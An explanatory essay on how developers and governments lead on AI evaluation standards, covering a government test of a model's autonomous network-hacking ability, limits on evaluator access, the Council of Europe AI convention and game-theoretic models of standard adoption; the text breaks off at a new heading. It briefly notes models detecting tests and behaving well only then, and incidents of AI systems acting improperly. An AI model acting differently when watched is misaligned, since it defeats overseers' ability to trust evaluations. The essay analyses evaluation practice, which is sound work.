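# Leadership in Setting AI Evaluation Standards Without Binding International Rules

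## What is an AI evaluation standard, and what counts as leading on one?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards work. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes, universities and specialist organisations also test them. An evaluation standard is a shared rule about what evaluators test, how they test it, who does the testing, what they report, or what follows from the result. No treaty in force sets such rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Some developers and governments have adopted standards anyway, at their own expense, hoping that rivals would do the same.

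### A test of hacking ability

In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested how well it could break into computer networks and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute had built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. The evaluators told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes, and so a rough measure of effort). Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged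 16.

The institute concluded from this only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it access. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-guarded target.

Even this one test involves five separate choices, and a standard could fix any of them.

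| Part of a standard | What it settles | In the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The task, and what counts as success | A 32-step attack ending in full takeover |
| The way of running it | Attempts, computing budget, tools, obstacles | Ten attempts, up to 100 million tokens each, no defenders |
| The threshold and its consequence | The result that triggers a safeguard, a delay or a halt | None; the institute published findings and security advice |
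| The report | What the evaluator discloses, and to whom | A public post with scores and caveats |
| The evaluator's access and independence | Who tests, what they see, for how long, with what ties to the developer | A government institute outside the company |

### Why agreement on one part does not carry over

Two evaluators could both adopt the network The Last Ones and publish different findings because they set different token limits. Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to the token limit, and the institute expects that a higher limit would have improved it further. If a standard specified the network but not the token limit, a developer who wanted a low score could get one by stopping the test early.

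Developers who agree on a measurement may also disagree on the threshold. One might hold back a model after a single complete takeover, while another might wait until a model beats a defended network. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, expects similar disagreement among governments. She thinks safety thresholds are best suited to like-minded countries, because thresholds reflect appetite for risk, but that the United States and China might agree on process standards such as incident response plans.

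A company can commit more firmly to reporting its evaluation results than to giving outsiders access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link evaluation results to safeguards and to decisions on training or release. One framework scored 64% for transparency about results and 25% for replication by third parties. Its developer had committed to publishing results for models it deploys, but promised only to "work with" third parties on testing its safeguards if it judged that a release warranted this and if good testers were available.

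Several evaluators have tried to set the terms of their access to models by adopting AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes what happened when SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before release. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, but OpenAI still set the schedule and agreed to five. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work.

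According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), that imbalance is general. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, which can serve as a scale for the last row of the table. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and can rule out serious deception at the highest. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

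An evaluator's independence depends on more than whether AI companies pay it. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It also said that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

Supporting outside testing in principle does not commit a developer to much. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the leading developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, favours third-party assessment "where appropriate". In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator. A four-day review would seem to satisfy the wording of the pledge that NPR quotes.

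### What international rules leave open

The first legally binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union. Article 16, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), obliges each party to have measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before their first use and after significant modification. The article addresses harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not mention dangerous capabilities. It specifies no test, method or threshold, and each party assesses for itself whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

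This looseness is deliberate. In the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) reasons that governments are best placed to make regulatory choices for their own circumstances, and leaves methods to them. According to the report, testing "may include" letting independent auditors see aspects of a system. The Council relies on technical standards for the finer points, so a government seeking an evaluation standard would have to look beyond the convention.

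The convention applies less directly to private developers, because each party may either apply the obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act, which, as NPR notes, recommends but does not require that large developers engage third-party evaluators. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights.

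The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The only ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. It counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state.

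Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, criticises the convention as a set of minimum standards without robust reporting or enforcement. The criticism of reporting is a little harsh, since parties must account for their measures within two years of joining, although they decide for themselves what those measures are.

A second agreement that may be relevant is the one twenty-nine countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, reports its aims as cooperation and AI that is "safe, fair and beneficial". These aims are much less specific than a test protocol.

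ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, publish standards that are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. Fort describes their process as slow, with revisions typically every five years. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, has outlined a draft on AI testing for them. It expects the draft to avoid prescribing particular testing methods because they are changing too fast. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives more specialised guidance. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of governments.

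### Why nobody can yet say which standard should win

NIST has good reason to be cautious, because a committee on a five-year cycle could not have kept up with recent changes in AI hacking ability. Before April 2025 no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. It failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, but a newer version of Mythos later solved that one too, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. The institute expects that tests on undefended networks will soon no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it is building harder ones.

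It is harder to establish what a score means outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make results informative beyond the settings in which researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, sees this getting worse as tests move from single models to systems with tools, and then to many agents acting together, because each addition brings new sources of variation. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test can meet a standard for good behaviour without behaving well elsewhere.

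Evaluations still have value. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, considers them among the best evidence on safety the industry has. Mallen himself thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

Because the science of AI evaluation is immature, a developer that tries to lead by moving first may be offering its rivals a test that will be obsolete within the year or that was never much good. A rival that declines to adopt it may be avoiding scrutiny or may honestly believe that the test measures little, and outsiders cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

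Among the five parts, the argument for waiting until the science settles is much stronger for tests and thresholds than for reporting and access. Evaluators cannot do a 20-day job in four days, whichever test they use, and a rule that reports must state the computing budget stays useful when the simulated networks change. Reporting and access still raise disagreements. Canada's AI Safety Institute, in a piece that the AI Security Institute summarises, argues for maximum transparency about methods while holding back details that could help an attacker or leak test questions into training data.

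### Leadership, and how to tell whether it worked

Leading on a standard means acting first, and giving something up to do so, in order to change what others do. A leader may delay a release, publish an embarrassing result, or let outsiders see trade secrets. A company that publishes a test its model already passes has acted first but given up almost nothing. A developer that tests only to improve its product may be imitated, but it did not set out to lead. A follower is a rival that adopts all or part of the standard because the leader did.

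Leadership in this sense excludes compulsion, such as when a foreign developer changes its testing because the EU's AI Act requires it to. It also excludes market dominance, where rivals adopt a big player's standard to avoid losing business, and the big player need not sacrifice anything. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. This would use market power, which may well work better than example but is a different kind of influence. Actual cases mix these kinds of influence. Csernatoni observes that foreign governments often copy EU laws because the laws are well made. That is closer to following a leader than an exporter's compliance is, though both can be called the "Brussels effect".

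To decide whether a leader made a difference, one has to ask: would rivals have done the same anyway? Let *Y* stand for how much of a standard a given rival adopts. The leader's effect on that rival is then

*effect = Y(leader moves) − Y(leader does not move)*

What the rival would have done without the leader can only be estimated. If it would have adopted the whole standard anyway, the leader's effect is zero, even if the rival's version closely matches the leader's. The effect can also be negative, for instance if a rival tests less because it can free-ride on the leader's published findings. Because each of the five parts can change independently, a leader may have a large effect on what rivals report and none on whom they give access.

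Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to collect, but it is mostly useful for ruling influence out. A rival that adopted a practice before the leader announced it was not following the announcement. Later adoption is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it, and a very short gap can even be evidence against it, because a company that publishes a long, detailed policy a week after its competitor had probably been writing it for months. There is stronger evidence of influence if the leader later drops the practice and the rival soon does the same.

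Similar content is stronger evidence of influence when the shared detail is unusual. Two developers may both test for hacking ability because they noticed the same danger, but they are unlikely to choose the same arbitrary threshold by coincidence. Even then, the similarity can come from a common source, such as an evaluator who asks every client the same AEF-1 questions.

Companies also give reasons for what they do, but these are not fully reliable. A company can easily praise a competitor's standard without having been influenced by it. An admission that the competitor forced a change of plan is stronger evidence of influence, especially in a document that the company did not write for the public.

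The main difficulty in crediting a leader is that rivals may adopt its practice for other reasons. NPR describes the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI to expand outside testing as following incidents in which AI systems acted improperly. OpenAI's chief executive voiced interest in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access, after Anthropic announced its own, but the same incidents may have prompted both moves. A law that developers expect, or a pledge they all signed, can also lead them to adopt the same practice. One can separate a leader's influence from such pressures by looking for rivals that faced the same incident or law and did not adopt the practice, or for a rival that adopted a burdensome detail the leader had introduced and that neither the incident nor the law called for.

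## When do rivals follow a standard they would not have chosen?

A developer that dislikes a rival's evaluation standard may still adopt it, because using the same standard as everyone else has advantages. Economists model this as a coordination game, in which each party gains from doing what the others do, though they may disagree on what that should be. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses such a game to explain how technology companies settle on compatible designs. If the companies share the same goals, they can agree on a design by meeting. If they favour different designs, a situation game theorists call the Battle of the Sexes, each may try to win by arguing for its favourite or by committing to it.

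### Two developers and two standards

Suppose developers A and B have each drawn up an evaluation standard. Each gains *m* if both use the same standard and *p* if it uses its own, so a developer whose standard both adopt gains *m + p*.

| Outcome | Payoffs if *m* = 3, *p* = 1 | Payoffs if *m* = 1, *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's standard | A 4, B 3 | A 4, B 1 |
| Both use B's standard | A 3, B 4 | A 1, B 4 |
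| Each uses its own | A 1, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |
| Each uses the other's | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

A moves first and adopts its own standard. B then gets *m* if it follows and *p* if it doesn't, so it follows only if *m* exceeds *p*. With *m* = 3 and *p* = 1, B follows, although it would have preferred to move first and get 4. With *m* = 1 and *p* = 3, B keeps its own standard, as it would have done had A not moved first.

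Leading also lowers A's payoff by *c*, for instance because A delays a release while it sets up the tests. With *m* = 3 and *p* = 1, A ends up with 4 − *c*, and whether leading is worthwhile depends on what would have happened otherwise. If B would have set the standard, A would have got 3 by following, so leading is worthwhile only if *c* is below *p*, or 1. If the two would have stayed apart, A would have got 1, so leading is worthwhile if *c* is below *m*, or 3. A developer should therefore be willing to give up more to break a deadlock than to set a standard before a rival does. With *m* = 1 and *p* = 3, A just loses *c*.

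Two developers can fail to match even when both would gain from it, because each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If they choose simultaneously, there is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither gains by changing its choice alone) where each backs its own standard with probability (*m + p*)/2*m*, which is two-thirds in the first example. They then match only four times in nine, and each can expect a payoff of 2, less than the 3 it would get by following. When a leader moves visibly, the other developer no longer has to guess which standard the leader will back.

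The move has to be hard to undo, though. With *m* = 3 and *p* = 1, A would rather switch to B's standard than keep a different one. If B thinks A can easily drop its standard, B can wait for A to switch. A long contract with an outside evaluator is therefore a stronger commitment than a policy the developer can rewrite next quarter.

In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) apply a similar leader-and-follower structure, called a Stackelberg game, to a regulator and an AI company. They cite a result that a leader does at least as well by moving first as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that an indifferent follower chooses what suits the leader. This holds for A in the example when *c* is zero, but once *c* is large enough, A would do better to wait. Zhang and colleagues model one leader and one follower, and leave several interacting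 followers to future work.

### When *m* falls short

When *m* is 1 and *p* is 3, the two developers do better using different standards, with a combined payoff of 6 instead of 5. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) argues that incompatible standards are not necessarily harmful, since users with different tastes value variety. They are more likely to be wasteful when tastes are similar, when a large shared network has strong benefits, and when money already spent makes switching difficult.

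In an intermediate range, B refuses a shared standard even though it would give the two a higher total. If *m* is 2 and *p* is 3, sharing A's standard gives A 5 and B 2, for a total of 7, while staying apart gives them 3 each, for a total of 6. B would lose 1 by following and A would gain 2, so A could compensate B and still be better off. It might pay the evaluator's fees or give B its test suite. *Coordination and Conflict* (Ahdieh 2015) discusses the same idea in financial regulation, where rich countries could in principle subsidise offshore financial centres that lose business under tougher securities rules. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, whom Ahdieh is answering, doubts that specialist regulators can arrange such deals, because they have authority over only one subject and so have little to trade.

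B may also be able to use both standards, which Farrell and Simcoe call "multi-homing". This is expensive with railway gauges, but a developer can run two hacking tests on the same model. If running the extra test reduces B's payoff by *k*, B gets *m + p − k*. With *m* = 1, *p* = 3 and *k* = 0.5, that is 3.5, compared with 3 from its own test alone. So a leader can spread a test even among rivals who prefer their own, as long as *k* is less than *m*. This doesn't work for thresholds, because a developer that accepts two has to obey the stricter one. If its own was the more lenient, it has in effect given it up.

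### How strict should the leader be?

A leader can also make its standard easier to follow by making it less strict. Suppose three developers prefer strictness levels of 8, 5 and 2, and each will join any standard within 3 points of its own preference. One can read this as a version of the first model in which sharing a standard adds 3 to a developer's payoff and each point of distance subtracts 1. A developer exactly 3 points away is indifferent, but joins by assumption.

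The strictest developer leads. If it proposes a standard of 8, only the developer that prefers 5 follows. If it proposes 5, both other developers follow. It has no reason to propose 6 or 7, because it would get a weaker standard than 8 without gaining another follower.

| What the leader does | Resulting levels | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8, 5, 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Proposes 8 | 8, 8, 2 | 6 | 2 |
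| Proposes 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Proposes 5 as a minimum and stays at 8 | 8, 5, 5 | 6 | 5 |

The better proposal depends on where the danger comes from. If the most careless developer is likely to cause the worst accident, proposing 5 is better, because it raises the lowest level from 2 to 5. If that developer is years behind and the other two build the dangerous models, proposing 8 is better. If the leader proposes 5 and also drops to 5 itself, the average is the same as with no leader, because its drop cancels out the rise in the lowest level.

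The last row avoids much of this trade-off. Fire hoses must all have the same diameter, whereas a developer can meet a common minimum on testing and then do more. But the leader then bears the cost of the three extra levels alone.

How many developers adopt a standard also depends on how much they value sharing one. If sharing were worth 6 instead of 3, the laxest developer would accept level 8. This could happen if each other developer on the standard adds 3 to its value. The developer at 5 would join the leader at 8, and the developer at 2 would then gain 6 from joining them both, just enough to offset its distance from level 8. In that case, a strict leader should recruit its nearest rival first rather than weaken the standard for the furthest one. But if the nearest rival refuses, neither rival will adopt the strict standard.

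### Committees and first movers

A developer can also negotiate a standard instead of moving first. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two approaches in a simple model. In a committee, the parties talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice, while in a market they don't negotiate and coordinate successfully if one chooses first and the rest follow. The committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A plausible reason is that committee members who back different standards can meet again, while companies that have each built their own are stuck with them.

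They also consider a mixture, in which the parties negotiate but any of them may act unilaterally in the meantime. In the model, this works better than the committee alone, even though one might expect unilateral action to undermine the talks. The result is encouraging for a developer that wants to adopt a standard early and still take part in an industry body, because it suggests that the two strategies are compatible.

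Later work is less favourable to committees. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a committee whose members bargain without compensation or real compromise, each side waiting for the other to give up. The delay helps to select better proposals when only their sponsors know how good they are, but it can do so much harm that an immediate random choice would be better. A neutral party that breaks deadlocks can improve on both waiting and random choice, even if it doesn't know which proposal is best. A government testing institute could plausibly fill this role among AI developers.

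Committee delays matter more for AI tests, which can go out of date before members agree on them, than for rules on reporting and access.

Scholars also disagree about how much informal groups of governments, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can achieve. Ahdieh describes two critics, Verdier and Chris Brummer, who think that networks of regulators achieve little once their members' interests diverge, because the networks cannot compel anyone. Ahdieh replies that the critics have misread the game theory. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players prefer different outcomes, but each would still rather match the other than not, so the obstacle is that neither can predict what the other will do. A network that only shares information can help them predict this. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a retreating army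 and its pursuer may both come to expect the retreat to end at a river because the river is the one conspicuous place to stop. A leader's standard could be adopted in the same way, because everyone expects everyone else to use it.

Ahdieh's argument is right, but only when *m* exceeds *p*. He says himself that conflict is compatible with coordination only while the players still prefer coordination to the alternatives. Verdier's offshore financial centres do not meet that condition, because they attract business by being lax. An AI developer that sells itself on having few restrictions would be in a similar position.

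### Power or preparation?

If rivals converge, they have to settle on one side's standard. With *m* = 3 and *p* = 1, both shared outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that neither developer can do better without the other doing worse. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Krasner argued that international disputes over communications were mostly of this kind. States agreed on what they wanted to avoid, he wrote, but not on which arrangement to adopt. They needed institutions, since all of them would have been worse off without any, but their relative bargaining power determined the terms.

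Krasner found no common rules for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the earth from a distance, usually by satellite). In both areas, states disagreed on basic principles and power was very unequal, so the stronger states had "simply done what they pleased". States did create common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where power was more even. On this account, a dominant developer or government with different principles from its rivals may have little reason to seek a shared evaluation standard.

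Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, start from the same game but ask who gets to move first. They argue that this depends largely on how well a country's own standard-setting system fits the international one, and expand on the argument in a later chapter, *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010). The standards bodies ISO and IEC have one member organisation per country and expect it to present a single national position. European countries usually have a single national body organised in a similar way. The United States has several hundred competing bodies, which share news of international proposals only with their paying members. American companies therefore tend to hear about proposals later and find it harder to agree on a common position. Mattli and Büthe call Europe's advantage "largely accidental", since nobody designed the national systems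 with it in mind.

A survey of companies in five manufacturing industries in the United States and four European countries received 1,385 responses. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which companies can influence a standard's content, 83% of European companies typically knew about a forthcoming standard, compared with just under 70% of American ones. Early involvement was important or very important to their influence, according to 79% of European companies and 73% of American ones. Initial proposals also differed from existing practice somewhat more often for American companies than for European ones. Fewer than 2% of companies on either side said they often asked their government to intervene.

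Büthe and Mattli take these results as evidence against explanations based on state power, because the United States and Europe are about equally powerful and yet their companies fare differently. In a later book, *The New Global Rulers*, they go further and say that influence over such standards does not depend on states' economic power. This seems to go too far. A comparison of two equally powerful regions is weak evidence about what happens between unequal ones, which is where Krasner found that common rules failed to appear. The survey also relies on companies' own accounts of why they succeeded. Still, it is good evidence that, among parties of similar strength who meet in the same committee, the well-prepared do better.

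ISO and IEC settle a standard's scope and basic principles early and do not normally reopen them. They define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and opponents must give technical reasons. An AI developer or government that brings a working test and data from it to the first meeting would therefore have an advantage over a larger rival that arrives later with objections. NIST's early outline of an AI testing standard fits this strategy, whether or not the agency intended it.

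### What is a common evaluation standard worth?

For many products, it is easy to see what *m* represents. When fire crews from other cities came to help with Baltimore's great fire, as Büthe and Mattli recount, most could only watch because their hoses did not fit the local hydrants. When two AI developers use different hacking tests, both models still work and still sell. The benefits of a common evaluation standard therefore have to come mainly from the people who read the results.

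One benefit is that customers and governments can compare models. But comparison hurts a developer that expects to do badly, so *m* can be negative for some rivals. Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, observe that a company in a network industry (one where a product is worth more the more people use it) must decide whether to be compatible with its rivals at all, and that companies may want different things.

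A common standard could also let a developer satisfy many regulators with one test. Büthe and Mattli's chapter describes how carmakers had to test their cars at least twice because American and European safety agencies required different crash-test dummies, even after both sides had helped to agree on a "World Side Impact Dummy" in 2004. They cite one estimate that differing product standards of all kinds cost the United States $20–40 billion in lost sales in 1998. A common standard would save AI developers much less today, because few regulators prescribe a particular test. The saving would grow if several governments began to require tests and, unlike the car safety agencies, accepted the same one.

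Public trust is harder to value. A developer can make a more convincing claim by passing a test it did not write than by grading itself. Büthe and Mattli note that large buyers, including governments, may insist on compliance with a standard, and that good product standards can make regulation lighter or even unnecessary. Avoiding a stricter law may be worth a lot to AI developers, but those that never adopted the standard would benefit too, so the prospect of lighter regulation gives each developer a reason to free-ride.

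Finally, standard terms would save developers and evaluators from negotiating access afresh for each model.

A rival has to weigh *p* against all this. Farrell and Simcoe list several reasons why companies favour their own designs, and most of them apply to evaluations. A developer that has built its own tests would have to replace them, and could no longer compare a new model with its older ones. It may suspect that a rival chose a threshold because the rival's model already passes. It may welcome standards except in the area where it has an edge; Farrell and Simcoe mention a networking start-up, Ember, that allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep new standards away from its core technology. They add that people become more sceptical of what interested parties say about their own designs when performance is hard to measure, as it clearly is in AI evaluation.

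Such suspicions are sometimes justified. In 1986 Japan's ski manufacturers obtained a safety standard that no foreign ski met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. According to Büthe and Mattli, foreign manufacturers had been shut out of the committee, and Japan withdrew the standard only when the sales season was nearly over.

For thresholds, *m* is probably below *p* at present, because sharing a threshold saves a developer little and a strict one can keep a product off the market. For reporting, *m* is more likely to exceed *p*, since stating the computing budget in a common format takes little work and makes the results more useful. The balance is less clear for access, where standard contracts would save effort but developers would lose control over schedules and secrets. For the tests themselves, the cost of running an additional one matters most, and a leader could reduce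 it by publishing the test or paying an outside evaluator to run it. Governments could change the balance for every part by agreeing to accept the same evidence.

### What the models leave out

In the models, a developer that adopts a standard also applies it. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* argues that international cooperation typically requires parties to bargain over which agreement to adopt and then to enforce it. Bargaining resembles a coordination game, while enforcement resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept it. Coordination models cover only the bargaining. Ahdieh is right that an agreement in a pure coordination game enforces itself, since nobody gains by leaving it. A city that agrees on a hose size has no reason to cheat, but a developer that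 agrees to a demanding evaluation may have one, because it can announce the standard, run fewer attempts than the standard requires, and keep the benefits for as long as nobody notices.

The models also assume that everyone knows everyone else's *m* and *p*. In practice, B has a reason to exaggerate its dislike of A's standard to make A give way, and A can't easily tell whether B is bluffing. David and Monroe's *Standards development strategies under incomplete information* (1994) partly attributes the slowness of committees to this kind of hidden information.

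The first example has only two developers. Mattli and Büthe concede that two-player games are "surely too simple" for real standard-setting, which involves many parties and often many options. They cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who argues that additional players do much less damage in a coordination game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and may sometimes help. In the strictness example, they could help because early adopters can make a standard more attractive to the rest.

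The models' most serious omission is the quality of the standard. Farrell and Simcoe write that economists have long argued about whether markets settle on inferior technologies, with the QWERTY keyboard as the usual example, and that natural experiments that would resolve the argument are hard to find. Evaluations raise a further difficulty because the payoffs in the models belong to the developers, while much of the harm from a bad test would fall on other people. Developers could all gain from sharing a test that their AI models pass easily, and *m* would then exceed *p* even though the standard protected nobody.

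## Does leading at one's own cost bring others along?

In a coordination game, a rival follows a leader because it gains from matching. But a rival benefits from lower risk whether or not it matches the leader. If one developer's tests prevent an accident that would have harmed the public and discredited the industry, its competitors gain too, although they paid for none of the testing. Economists call this a public good because people can benefit from it without paying, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. They expect developers to provide too little of it, since each weighs the full cost of its tests against only its own share of the benefit. A leader that pays for more testing might get others to do the same by shaming, persuading or helping them, but it might also leave them with less need to test.

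### When moving first lowers the total

In 1994 the economist Hal Varian showed that parties who contribute to a public good one after another never supply more in total than parties who contribute simultaneously, and sometimes supply less. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues explained the reasoning and tested it on students in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (2009).

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose an amount of testing effort *g*, and their efforts add up to a total *G*. Developer *i* receives

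*payoff = aᵢ ln(G) − gᵢ*

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of effort is worth less than the one before. Let *a* be 10 for A and 8 for B, so that A cares somewhat more about safety. An extra unit of effort is worth *a*/*G* to a developer and costs it 1. A therefore wants the total to reach 10, and B wants it to reach only 8. If they choose simultaneously, A supplies 10 and B, who has more testing than it would have paid for, supplies nothing.

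If A moves first, it can commit to supplying nothing. B then supplies 8. A would have liked a total of 10, but it prefers getting 8 without supplying any of it.

| Order | A's effort | B's effort | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| A first | 0 | 8 | 8 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| B first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.0 | 18.4 |

All three totals fall well short of 18, which would maximise the combined payoff.

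A more public-spirited A might move first and supply 5. B would then add 3, the total would still be 8, and A would be 5 worse off than if it had done nothing. A can raise the total only by supplying more than 8, and B would then contribute nothing. Self-interest would lead A to do this only if it valued safety far more than B does, with an *a* above 8*e*, or about 21.7.

A similar problem arises with pollution. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) studies a country that cuts its emissions unilaterally. At best, total emissions fall by less than the country's own cut, and at worst they rise. To illustrate the best case, suppose each of two countries gains 12*G* − *G*²/2 from total cuts of *G* and pays *g*²/2 for its own cut of *g*. Acting in its own interest, each cuts by 4. If one country then cuts by 6 on principle, the other reduces its cut to 3, and total cuts rise from 8 to 9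 instead of 10. The worst case could arise in later negotiations, since a country that has already made its cuts has less to offer in return for others' cuts.

*Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free-riding, "carbon leakage" and an income effect. Leakage happens when polluting production moves to places that have not cut emissions. AI has a close equivalent, since a developer that delays a release to test it may lose some customers to a competitor that tests less. The income effect arises because a country's wealth affects how much it will pay for a cleaner environment. A competitor that gains customers likewise has more money for testing, though it need not spend the money that way.

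All this assumes that one developer's effort can replace another's, which is true of only some testing. If A works out how to measure a dangerous ability, B doesn't need to repeat the research. But A's tests of its own models, however thorough, don't make B's safeguards any stronger.

Suppose instead everyone's safety depends on the less careful developer, so that *G* in the formula is the lower of the two efforts rather than their sum. B can no longer leave the work to A, and will match A's effort up to 8. If they choose simultaneously, they may settle on any shared level up to 8, including a very low one if each expects little of the other. If A moves first, it supplies 8 and B matches it, so leading now helps even though preferences are the same as before. Setting an example should therefore do more to get developers to test their own models than to get them to contribute research that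 anyone can use.

### Convincing rivals that testing is worthwhile

So far both developers have known what testing is worth. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can persuade people to follow voluntarily when the leader has an incentive to mislead them. His leader knows better than the rest of the team what a project will return, and gains when they work hard. As *Leading the Ignorant* explains, the leader can convince them by visibly working harder when the return is high. Words alone would not convince them, because the leader wants them to work hard whatever the return.

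In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) tested a simple version of this idea on 192 students. In each of 18 rounds, the experimenters paired a leader with a follower. Each could keep 40 pence or contribute it, and every contribution paid both of them 0, 30 or 60 pence. The three values were equally likely, and in half the sessions only the leader knew which one applied.

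A follower who doesn't know the value of contributing expects it to return 30 pence, and so keeps the 40. If the follower sees the leader contribute, it can infer that the value is either 30 or 60 pence, which average 45, so it should contribute too. The leader therefore has a reason to contribute when the value is 30, because it loses 10 pence on its own contribution but gains 30 from the follower's. When the value is zero, the leader gains nothing by contributing, even if the follower does the same.

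The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Followers copied 81% of the contributions they saw, and total contributions were about 50% higher than when the leader's choice was hidden. But when both players knew the value, seeing the leader's choice did not significantly change the total. The results at 30 pence, where contributing benefits the pair but loses the contributor money, show why.

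| Share who contributed at a value of 30 pence | Leader's choice hidden | Leader's choice visible |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, when only they knew the value | 15% | 75% |
| Followers, when only leaders knew the value | 29% | 64% |
| Leaders, when both knew the value | 16% | 27% |
| Followers, when both knew the value | 27% | 9% |

In the last row, visibility did harm. Most leaders kept their money, and no follower who saw a leader do so contributed. Similarly, a prominent AI developer that publicly refuses to test may do more to discourage others from testing than one whose practices nobody can see.

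An AI developer sometimes resembles Hermalin's informed leader. If it finds a dangerous ability in a model more advanced than any its competitors have, it knows something they don't, and delaying the release is more likely to convince them than a warning. This information advantage lasts only until competitors build and test similar models.

Competition also weakens the signal. In the experiment, leaders gained nothing from a follower's wasted contribution, whereas a developer may gain customers when a rival delays a product needlessly. Suppose the leader earned an extra 50 pence whenever the follower gave up its 40. The leader could then contribute even when the value was zero, losing 40 pence but ending up 10 ahead if the follower copied it. A follower who understood this could no longer rule out a value of zero. AI developers can therefore reasonably suspect that a competitor's caution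 is a way of slowing them down. To be convincing, the leader has to give up more than it could gain by fooling its rivals.

Potters and colleagues also point out that Hermalin's model does not allow one person's contribution to crowd out another's. If it did, they write, moving in sequence would often reduce contributions. Hermalin and Varian can therefore both be right, depending on whether the leader's effort does more to inform followers than to spare them effort of their own. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, object that Hermalin leaves no room for a leader who inspires people.

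*Leadership in Teams* (Meidinger and Villeval, 2002) also tested Hermalin's theory in an experiment, but found that a leader's example worked more through reciprocity, the wish to return a favour, than through information. Potters and colleagues suggest that the experiments' designs explain the difference. Their own game was simple and kept changing the pairs, while Meidinger and Villeval's was more complicated and let the same people interact repeatedly, which gave them more opportunity to reciprocate. The leading AI developers are few and have watched one another for years, so in this respect their situation is closer to the repeated game.

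### Making it cheaper to follow

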